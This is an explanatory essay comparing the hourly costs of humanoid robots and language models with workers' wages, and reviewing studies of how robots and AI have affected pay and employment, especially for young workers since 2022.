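Factors other than price could also change. If better software doubled a robot's working speed, each packed box would cost half as much, the same saving as 23 years of prices falling 3% a year. Speed could plausibly double much sooner, since most robots are still several times slower than people. So although the 40-year figure is a reasonable projection of past prices, it is a poor forecast of when robots will cost less than workers.

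### Why a robot can cost $2 or $51 an hour

Published estimates of what a humanoid robot costs per hour vary widely. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, cites $2 from the consultancy Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from the bank JPMorgan, and more than $35 from reports on early industrial use. The $2 estimate covers energy, software, network costs and scheduled maintenance, but not the cost of the robot itself.

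Once the purchase price is included, a robot's hourly cost depends heavily on how many hours it works. A $90,000 robot that lasts five years adds $9 to the cost of each hour if it works 2,000 hours a year, and $18 if it works 1,000. An employer can pay a person for only the hours it needs, but has to pay for a robot even when the robot is idle.

Agility Robotics leases out a humanoid robot called Digit that moves plastic crates in warehouses. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, puts the lease at about $102,000 a year, plus a $25,000 deployment fee. Spreading the fee over five years adds $5,000 a year, for a total of about $107,000 a year. Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits.

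| Digit's weekly schedule | Cost per hour | Cost per hour of human output if Digit is half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $51 | $103 |
| 68 hours | $30 | $61 |
| 120 hours (two 10-hour shifts, six days a week) | $17 | $34 |

If Digit works as fast as a person, it costs less than a worker once it runs more than about 68 hours a week. But Rojas notes that Agility hasn't published how many crates Digit moves in an hour, and JPMorgan estimates that about two humanoids are currently needed to match one worker. At half a person's speed, Digit would have to work 135 of the 168 hours in a week to break even. Few warehouses have enough suitable work to keep it busy that long.

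Minevich gives a lower figure of about $40 an hour on a single shift, based on Agility's cost model for its next robot. The five-year total in that model is about $400,000, compared with $535,000 for the lease and fee. At that lower cost, the robot breaks even at about 2,700 hours a year, or 52 hours a week. Neither price necessarily reflects Agility's cost of supplying the robots, since the company had an operating loss of $140.2 million on net sales of $1.78 million in 2025.

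A robot costs too much if it has only part-time work to do. The stockroom clerk packs for 20 hours a week, and at $20 an hour that costs the firm about $20,800 a year. Leasing a Digit robot for the same work would cost five times as much, even if it packed as fast as the clerk. In exposure scores, packing makes up half of the clerk's job, but the firm has far too little packing to justify a robot.

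One solution, which Minevich calls "Labor-as-a-Service", is for the supplier to charge for finished work instead of for the machine. A firm that pays for each packed order doesn't lose money when the robot is slow or idle. But the supplier takes on that risk, and will presumably charge small customers more or turn them away.

### Would cheaper machines be enough?

Some robots already cost far less than Digit. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 humanoid in 2024 at $16,000. Spread over five years of 2,000 hours each, that would be $1.60 an hour. But the basic model has no working hands and runs for about two hours on a battery, so it couldn't do Digit's job. Still, its price shows that a walking, human-shaped machine doesn't have to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

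Even a cheap robot can be expensive to use if it needs a lot of supervision. Suppose a person who costs $30.50 an hour supervises two robots, each half as fast as a worker. Together the robots do one worker's job, but the firm pays $30.50 an hour for supervision alone, so it would save nothing even if the robots were free. If the same person could supervise ten robots, supervision would cost about $6 for each hour of human output.

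Installation limits the effect of cheaper machines in the same way. If the machine accounts for half of the total cost and installation and upkeep for the rest, an 80% cut in the machine's price lowers the total by 40%. A robot that had cost three times as much as employing a dishwasher would still cost 1.8 times as much.

Cheap Chinese hardware could therefore speed up adoption most where robots already work quickly and mostly unattended, as in some warehouses. In kitchens and on building sites, employers also need robots that are easier to install and can deal with unexpected situations by themselves. Minevich calls a robot that needs an engineer after every change in its surroundings "an ongoing integration project".

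### Low pay as a form of protection

Many of the jobs most exposed to robots pay less than average, which makes it harder to justify using robots for them. A robot that costs $60,000 a year might replace a worker who costs $75,000, but it won't replace one who does the same work for $45,000. Nissan, for example, used fewer robots in its factories in India, where labor costs less, than in its factories in Japan.

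Workers gain little from this kind of protection, because a pay rise weakens it. If a packer's cost to the firm rose by 10%, from $49,000 to $53,900, the yearly saving from a robot would rise from $3,600 to $8,500. To match the robot's cost, a packer who costs $49,000 would have to accept a cut of about 7%.

The robot's price could limit packers' pay even in warehouses that never buy one, because employers could threaten to. If the robot's cost fell by 3% a year, it would be about $33,500 after ten years, nearly a third below what a packer costs now. An employer would need a reason to keep paying a packer more than that, such as the packer's ability to switch to other tasks on a busy day.

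Pay also affects which robots companies develop. A robot that could do the work of well-paid electricians would save its buyers much more than one that washed dishes. Low pay therefore helps protect dishwashers from being replaced, while electricians depend more on their work being hard to automate.

### What language models cost compared with wages

High pay makes adopting language models more attractive, and firms don't need a machine for each worker. Nakamura notes that a company can copy software and distribute it widely, but has to build, install and maintain every robot separately.

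Suppose a subscription to a language model costs $100 a month. It pays for itself if each month it saves five hours of the clerk's time at $20 an hour, or one hour and 40 minutes of an accountant's time at $60. A Digit robot at $8,500 a month has to replace 279 hours of work at $30.50 an hour to break even, well over the roughly 173 hours a full-time worker puts in each month.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26% of US adults who use AI at work said a task well suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it. If a four-hour task takes one hour with AI, the time saved is worth $180 for the accountant and $60 for the clerk. The survey answers are people's own estimates for tasks that suit AI, so they don't show how much time AI saves across a whole job.

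The cost of using a model also tends to rise with workers' pay. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) measures computing costs in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and matches each conversation with Claude to the occupation whose workers usually do that task. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations typically use 2.07 times as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. About 44% of the link between tokens and pay comes from the kind of output, since people in well-paid jobs more often want output that takes a lot of computing.

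For example, marketing managers earn $80 an hour, about 2.2 times the $37 that editors earn, while conversations about managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. Suppose a model saves an hour of an editor's time for $2 of computing and an hour of a manager's time for $5. The firm gains $35 on the editor and $75 on the manager. The manager's higher pay more than doubles the gain, but the firm gains slightly less per dollar spent on computing.

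The pattern has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. Token counts are an imperfect measure of cost, because Anthropic didn't adjust them for which model produced them, and some models cost more per token than others.

For many tasks, the person's time probably costs more than the model. If a model drafts a report for $1 and an accountant spends ten minutes checking it, the checking costs $10. Anthropic found that people take 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about the best-paid work as in those about the worst-paid. Long-running agents may reverse this by using far more computing and far less of a person's time, so handing over a whole project may be expensive even if a single conversation is cheap.

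### When software cost too much

Software can also be too expensive to replace people. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated whether US firms would save money by automating visual tasks, such as checking products for faults. Computer vision could do tasks that accounted for about 1.6% of wages outside farming, but at the prices of the time it would have saved firms money on only about a quarter of that work, or 0.4% of wages.

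Their best-known example is a small bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. The bakers spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients, so automating the checks could save at most:

5 × $48,000 × 6% = $14,400 a year

A camera system could do the checking, but developing and maintaining one for a single bakery would cost far more than the $14,400 a year it could save. A supplier that sold the same system to 1,000 bakeries could spread the development cost across all of them, and their possible savings would total $14.4 million a year. Svanberg and colleagues found that automation would pay off more often if firms shared systems.

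Newer AI models that can interpret images have lowered this barrier, because a firm may no longer have to train a separate system for each task. The 2024 estimate is therefore probably too low for today's vision software.

### Barriers other than price

Employers may be slow to adopt a robot even if it saves money. Anthropic names capabilities, people's preferences and regulation as further barriers. For example, a city that bans driverless taxis protects taxi drivers' jobs even if the driverless taxis are cheaper. Diners may pay extra for a human waiter, but probably not for a human dishwasher.

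Liability can discourage employers too. If a robot drops a crate on someone, the injured person might blame the employer, the robot's maker or the firm that installed it. Insurers can't easily price that risk until they have enough accident records. The expected cost of claims could cancel a saving as small as the $3,600 on a packer.

Managers may also not know enough about robots to judge whether one would pay for itself. Jacobs describes research on collaborative robots which finds that decision-makers often don't know what the robots could do for their business, and that firms lack staff who can reconfigure the robots or fix problems. Supporters of a purchase also struggle to make a convincing business case to colleagues.

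Adoption of humanoid robots is still tiny. Rojas reports that Digit robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites in nearly three years. That is about what 11 full-time employees would work in the same period.

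## Have exposed jobs lost pay or employment?

Humanoid robots have worked too few hours to affect wages much, but factories have used robot arms since the 1960s. In the United States, the occupations and areas most exposed to robot arms have lost pay and employment compared with others. In several other countries, total employment held up. The data on language models cover only four years. Young Americans in exposed jobs have fared worse since late 2022, and economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

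### Three studies of industrial robots

To build the robot index in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), Webb extracted verb-noun pairs from robot patents and O\*NET's task descriptions. The stockroom clerk's main task, for example, would give the pair "pack, parts". A task scores high if its pairs are common in robot patents, and an occupation's score combines the scores of its tasks.

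Webb then followed US occupations from 1980 to 2010, and compared those three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking with those a quarter of the way up. The more exposed occupations' share of employment within their industries fell by 9% to 18%, and their wages fell by 8% to 14%, relative to the less exposed ones. The decline of a whole industry such as textiles can't explain the fall in employment share, because the comparison is within industries. Imports could still explain part of it if they eliminated production jobs but not head-office jobs in the same industry.

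Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, measuring the number of robots installed per million hours worked. Successful industries may buy more robots, so they also needed a predictor of robot purchases that didn't depend on recent success. They listed the jobs that manufacturers sell robots for, such as welding and painting, matched them to American occupations in 1980, and calculated the share of each industry's hours that those occupations filled. Industries with a larger share of these "replaceable hours" later installed more robots.

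Robots added an estimated 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, or about 5% over 14 years. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones. They estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry had adopted. A zone where many people made cars was highly exposed, because carmakers had bought many robots. To avoid picking up problems peculiar to American industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted adoption in the United States from adoption in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

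Those percentages are small because one robot per thousand workers is a small increase. If 60 of every 100 adults have jobs, there are about 1,670 adults for every 1,000 workers, and 0.2% of them is just over three people. Each robot therefore eliminated about three jobs. American firms added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the total effect over that period was also about 0.2 points.

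### Why the results differ

The three studies count different people. Suppose a car plant installs robots, lays off 50 welders and hires 20 technicians. The town's shops then cut 10 jobs because fewer people have wages to spend. The cars become cheaper and sell better, so a steelmaker in another state hires 15 people.

| What a researcher counts | Change in jobs |
|---|---|
| Welders | −50 |
| The car industry | −30 |
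| The town | −40 |
| The whole country | −25 |

Webb's occupations correspond to the first row, Graetz and Michaels's industries to the second, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimates to the third. In an area with one more robot per thousand workers, employment fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77% relative to other areas, nearly twice the national effect. The national figures include other areas' gains from cheaper goods. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated those gains with a model of trade between areas, so the national figures are less certain than the local ones.

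Differences between countries also matter. Graetz and Michaels covered mostly European countries, where laid-off workers may have had more help finding new jobs, or exporters may have gained more from lower costs.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) supports this explanation with evidence from Germany, using a measure of local exposure much like Acemoglu and Restrepo's. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but new jobs in services fully offset the loss. Workers already in the affected plants often stayed and took on new tasks, so the losses fell mainly on young people who would otherwise have started there.

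In Japan, robots seem to have increased employment. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) studies 1978 to 2017, when different kinds of robot became cheaper at different speeds. A fall in the price of welding robots helps carmakers more than electronics firms, which mainly need robots for assembly. Industries whose robots became cheaper bought more of them and employed more people.

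Studies that compare individual firms can make robots look better for employment than they are. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found that French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 took on more workers. Their competitors lost sales and cut jobs, and employment in the industry as a whole fell. The competitors' job losses widened the gap between firms with and without robots, so a comparison of the two groups would have mistaken those losses for evidence that robots create jobs.

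Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate is still good evidence that factory robots reduced employment in the United States, but the later studies show that it doesn't reliably predict the effect of robots in other countries.

### Fifty years of robots

Anthropic looked at a longer period and a wider range of machines, and found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs more exposed to robots than in other jobs. InternetUA gives 1977 as the starting year.

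Anthropic estimates that robots become able to do about 2% of the remaining physical work each year. They still can't do 26% of today's physical work. If that share had shrunk by 2% a year since 1977, it would have started at 26% ÷ 0.98⁴⁹, or about 70%. This implies that robots could have done about 30% of today's physical work in 1977, when very few workplaces had any. The result is less surprising given how broadly Anthropic defines both robots and the settings that count, but it still shows that robots can be capable of work long before they are widely used for it.

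The date chosen for each capability could change the results. In 1995 a van built at Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for most of a trip across the United States, but Waymo opened fully driverless taxi rides to the general public only in 2020. If driving counts as exposed from 1995, three decades of drivers' wages are evidence about robots, compared with only the last six years if it counts from 2020. The later date is better for studying wages, because employers couldn't replace drivers with a research vehicle.

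It would be worse to sort jobs by what robots can do today and then look back to 1977. Taxi drivers would count as exposed throughout, so any fall in their pay during the 1980s would be blamed on robots, although no robot could have taken their jobs for most of that time.

Trade and computers are the main rival explanations for the 50-year pattern. Chinese imports grew rapidly in the early 2000s and displaced many American factory workers, some of whom did jobs that robots can do. Computers also lowered pay in some physical jobs without any robots, as when stock clerks lost their more expert tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked both explanations for the period they studied. The areas exposed to robots were mostly not those most exposed to Chinese imports or computers, and their main result held after they adjusted for both. But that result covers only factory robots, so trade or computers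 could still explain the pattern for packers or drivers.

Construction workers and mechanics have also lost pay relative to other workers since 1980, but robots still do very little on building sites, so they can't have caused much of this fall. Weaker unions and the rising pay of graduates are more likely causes. Both would also have hurt workers in jobs that robots can do, so pay in those jobs might have fallen relative to office jobs even without robots.

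A better test would compare manual jobs with similar wages and import competition, before and after robots became able to do one of them. It would also account for the price of robots.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence of harm from language models concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms up to September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers and customer service representatives, fell by 16% relative to the least exposed.

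The 16% is a gap between groups, not the share of these workers who lost a job. Between late 2022 and September 2025, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while the number of older workers in them rose by 6% to 9%. A firm can produce this pattern without dismissing anyone if it stops replacing young workers who leave or turn 26.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out other causes by comparing workers within the same firm at the same time, so a retailer that froze all hiring could not produce the result. The fall remained when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. Using records of what people ask Claude to do, they also found that young workers' employment fell where AI mostly automates the work and grew where it mostly helps people do it. In occupations with few graduates, employment fell behind for exposed workers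 up to the age of 40.

They suggest that AI competes most directly with knowledge people can write down, including what students learn from books. Experienced programmers also know things a model can't easily learn from a textbook, such as which customer always changes the order at the last minute.

### Trouble before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in jobs exposed to language models began rising months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They estimated this risk for 22 broad occupation groups from monthly unemployment insurance claims. Workers in exposed jobs are usually much less likely to claim than workers in unexposed jobs such as construction, but this gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in exposed jobs levelled off instead of rising faster.

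Interest rates fit this timing better. The US Federal Reserve began raising them eight months before ChatGPT's release, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were already cutting back. Frank and colleagues found a large increase in unemployment risk in exposed jobs after ChatGPT when they left interest rates out of their analysis. Once they allowed interest rates to affect exposed jobs more than others, the increase was no longer statistically significant and explained almost none of the variation.

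Frank and colleagues describe an experiment that makes it less likely that employers cut hiring in early 2022 because they expected AI to improve. Researchers showed employers evidence that AI could automate more white-collar work than the employers had thought. The employers updated their views of AI but kept the same hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new kinds of jobs and more training.

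Insurance claims miss many new graduates, who may not have worked long enough to qualify. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from the class of 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and again the gap opened before ChatGPT's release.

This seriously weakens the case for treating November 2022 as the start of AI's effect on jobs, but it doesn't prove that AI has had no effect since. Unemployment risk in computing jobs did rise after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California and Washington, and Frank and colleagues accept that AI may have contributed there.

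Higher interest rates also don't fully explain the payroll results, though they may have contributed. They might lead a company to stop hiring junior programmers but keep hiring warehouse staff, and comparing workers within the same firm would not remove that effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no similar link between exposure and young workers' employment in earlier years, even during the pandemic. This only partly rules out interest rates as a cause, because US rates had not risen so quickly for about four decades. The difference between automated and assisted work is harder to explain with interest rates, so it is the stronger evidence that AI played some part.

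### Why unemployment has barely moved

In their March 2026 report for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none. The gap has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, and the small increase they found among exposed workers could easily be due to chance. They estimate that their method could detect a change of about 1 percentage point, so it would detect a white-collar recession that doubled exposed workers' unemployment from 3% to 6%.

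A fall in employment among young workers could go unnoticed in the unemployment rate for exposed occupations. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of exposed workers, and their employment falls by 16%. That removes about 1.3% of the exposed workforce. If half of those people look for work and are counted as unemployed in exposed occupations, the unemployment rate for those occupations rises by about 0.6 percentage points, which is too little to detect. Many others would not appear in the figures, because new graduates have no previous occupation to report.

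Massenkoff and McCrory therefore looked at hiring directly. Each month, about 2% of 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job in an unexposed occupation, and that rate stayed stable. The rate at which they started exposed jobs averaged 14% below its 2022 level in the period after ChatGPT, though the result only just reached statistical significance. Workers over 25 had no such fall. (The first version of the chart had the labels of the two groups reversed, an error that Anthropic corrected on March 8, as TechInformed notes.)

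The finding of fewer job starts agrees in direction with the payroll study, but it need not mean more hardship. Some of these young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, found different work or gone back to university. People also make mistakes when they describe their jobs in surveys, and a small error can look like a change of occupation.

McCrory updated the unemployment comparison in July 2026 and reached the same conclusion. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Lichtenberg (2026) contrasts this with a May 2025 warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, far below that range, but the five-year period doesn't end until May 2030.

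McCrory accepts that young people now find it harder to get exposed jobs. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), he points out that the US labour market has cooled more since 2022 than in any other recession-free period on record. Employers have hired and dismissed few people, which hurts first-time job seekers most. Advertisements for software engineering jobs have also grown faster than average since May 2025, when they should have kept falling if AI were steadily replacing programmers.

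The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects modestly slower employment growth in more exposed jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower. At that rate, growth for computer programmers, whose exposure score is 75%, would be about 4.5 points lower than for a job with no exposure. The older Eloundou scores do not predict the BLS projections.

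### When the rater changes the result

Most of these studies depend on exposure scores, and different language models give different scores. Yin and colleagues tested how much this affects employment estimates by running the same analysis with scores from three models. The analysis compares changes over time in more and less exposed groups. With data on individuals, the largest estimated effect was 2.4 times the smallest. With data on counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant negative effect, and another's gave a positive but insignificant effect.

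An invented example shows how the sign can change. Two counties, Northfield and Southfield, each have 100 workers. In each county, 50 workers do the same mix of jobs as 50 workers in the other. The remaining 50 are 30 clerks and 20 teachers in Northfield, and 20 clerks and 30 teachers in Southfield. Both raters give the shared jobs an average score of 0.3. The first rater gives clerks 0.8 and teachers 0.4, and the second gives clerks 0.6 and teachers 0.7.

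| | Northfield | Southfield |
|---|---|---|
| Change in employment | −1% | +1% |
| Exposure, first rater | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Exposure, second rater | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Switching from the first rater's scores to the second's changes which county is more exposed, from the one that lost jobs to the one that gained them, even though the counties and their workers are the same.

This problem especially affects comparisons between counties. Each county has a broad mix of jobs, so average scores are close together, and a modest disagreement about one large occupation can change which county ranks as more exposed. The problem is smaller when researchers compare extreme groups. Almost any rater would score software developers above nursing aides, so the payroll finding probably doesn't depend much on the choice of rater. Frank and colleagues also got similar results with several other measures, including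 one based on the use of Claude.

### Has pay fallen instead?

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found almost the opposite of the payroll study. Writing for the investment firm Apollo, they compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and used records of Claude's use to identify the highly exposed ones. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in those occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. They estimate that 5.8 million workers together lose at least $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

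The two studies disagree less about employment than they seem to. Edlich and Slok looked at workers of all ages in an occupation together, and the payroll study also found that employment of older workers did not fall. A fall among 22- to 25-year-olds could therefore be too small to show in the total.

Studies of pay have conflicting results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in salary trends between more and less exposed workers of any age. Frank and colleagues cite Danish research that found no measurable effect on earnings, even in workplaces where nearly everyone used chatbots, and an American study that found small wage gains.

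Edlich and Slok's results are a reason to doubt that AI caused the fall. The decline was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, while the best-paid workers had no significant decline. Chatbots are most useful in well-paid desk jobs, so it is surprising that the loss was concentrated among low-paid service workers. Wages at the bottom had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, when employers struggled to find staff, and their growth may have slowed once the shortage eased. Employers might still be using AI to make some low-paid jobs easier to fill. Autor and Thompson's model predicts this effect when machines take over a job's harder tasks.

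Pay can hold steady even when automation harms workers. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, models how young people choose careers when early jobs teach them skills for later ones. If automation makes an occupation less attractive, fewer people enter it, and the smaller supply of workers supports the pay of those who remain. For example, if firms want 10% fewer junior analysts and 10% fewer graduates apply, analysts' pay may hardly change, even though some graduates have settled for careers they would not otherwise have chosen.

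Those choices could matter for years, because programmers and financial analysts often become managers, and someone who doesn't get the first job may not become a manager later. In Gaur's model, automating one occupation can lead firms to automate more of the jobs further up the same career ladder. A study of current pay would not show these effects until the young workers reached their thirties or forties.

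Studying exposed subjects still seems to help graduates in the job market. Frank and colleagues compared millions of university syllabi with the tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT appeared, graduates whose courses overlapped more with those tasks found their first job sooner, and earned more if they entered a highly exposed occupation. The salaries are estimated from details such as job title and employer, and stronger students may choose those courses. But graduates who learned these skills should have done worse if AI had already made the skills worthless.

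### Evidence from late 2026

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives early evidence from a company where people use AI agents heavily. By August 2026, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Junior roles made up a smaller share of the technical positions the company was hiring for. Output per person rose, and the same employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools.

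The junior share of hires can fall even as the number of junior hires rises. If a company makes 100 technical hires one year, 30 of them junior, and 200 the next, 40 of them junior, the junior share falls from 30% to 20% but the number rises by a third. This may be happening at a fast-growing AI company. At a firm that hires the same number of people each year, a smaller junior share would mean fewer junior hires.

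Wilmers and colleagues also explain why companies might come to prefer experienced workers. At Anthropic, even employees outside technical teams would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff therefore spend more time building ways to monitor agents, and hiring managers now give more weight to judgement and autonomy relative to technical knowledge. Young workers have had less chance to develop and demonstrate that kind of judgement. Anthropic is an unusual employer, though, because it makes the agents, its staff know them better than almost anyone, and it has a commercial interest in showing that they raise output.

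### Decades of robots and four years of chatbots

The effect of robots on jobs is easier to study than the effect of language models, because robots arrived slowly and in few places. Carmakers owned nearly 40% of American industrial robots in the period that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied, so researchers could compare Detroit with areas that had hardly any. Robot makers also reported how many robots they sold to each industry. ChatGPT became available to nearly every kind of office across the country on a single day, while interest rates were rising, and no one has an equivalent count of how much AI each industry uses. The share of firms that reported using AI rose sharply when the Census Bureau revised its survey questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026).

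The payroll and unemployment insurance data also stop in autumn 2025. Employers were then using much weaker models than today's, and many had only begun to try agents, so the studies can't show how the 2026 models have affected employment. Studies of robots have less of this problem because a welding robot bought in 1995 was still much the same machine five years later.

Four years may also be too short for an effect to become clear. Massenkoff told Axios that the damage from Chinese imports in the early 2000s took years to show up clearly. Robots' effect would have been even harder to notice at the time. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots eliminated about 3.3 jobs per 1,000 workers over 14 years, or roughly one per 1,000 in an average four-year period. If language models had the same effect, and every lost job came from the most exposed quarter of workers, unemployment in that quarter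 would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, which Massenkoff and McCrory's method would probably not detect.

In the German research, robots mostly left existing workers in their jobs but reduced openings for young people. The same pattern appears in American payroll data since 2022. Hiring figures for people under 25 could therefore reveal an effect of AI well before the overall unemployment rate does, if researchers can separate it from the effect of a weak job market.
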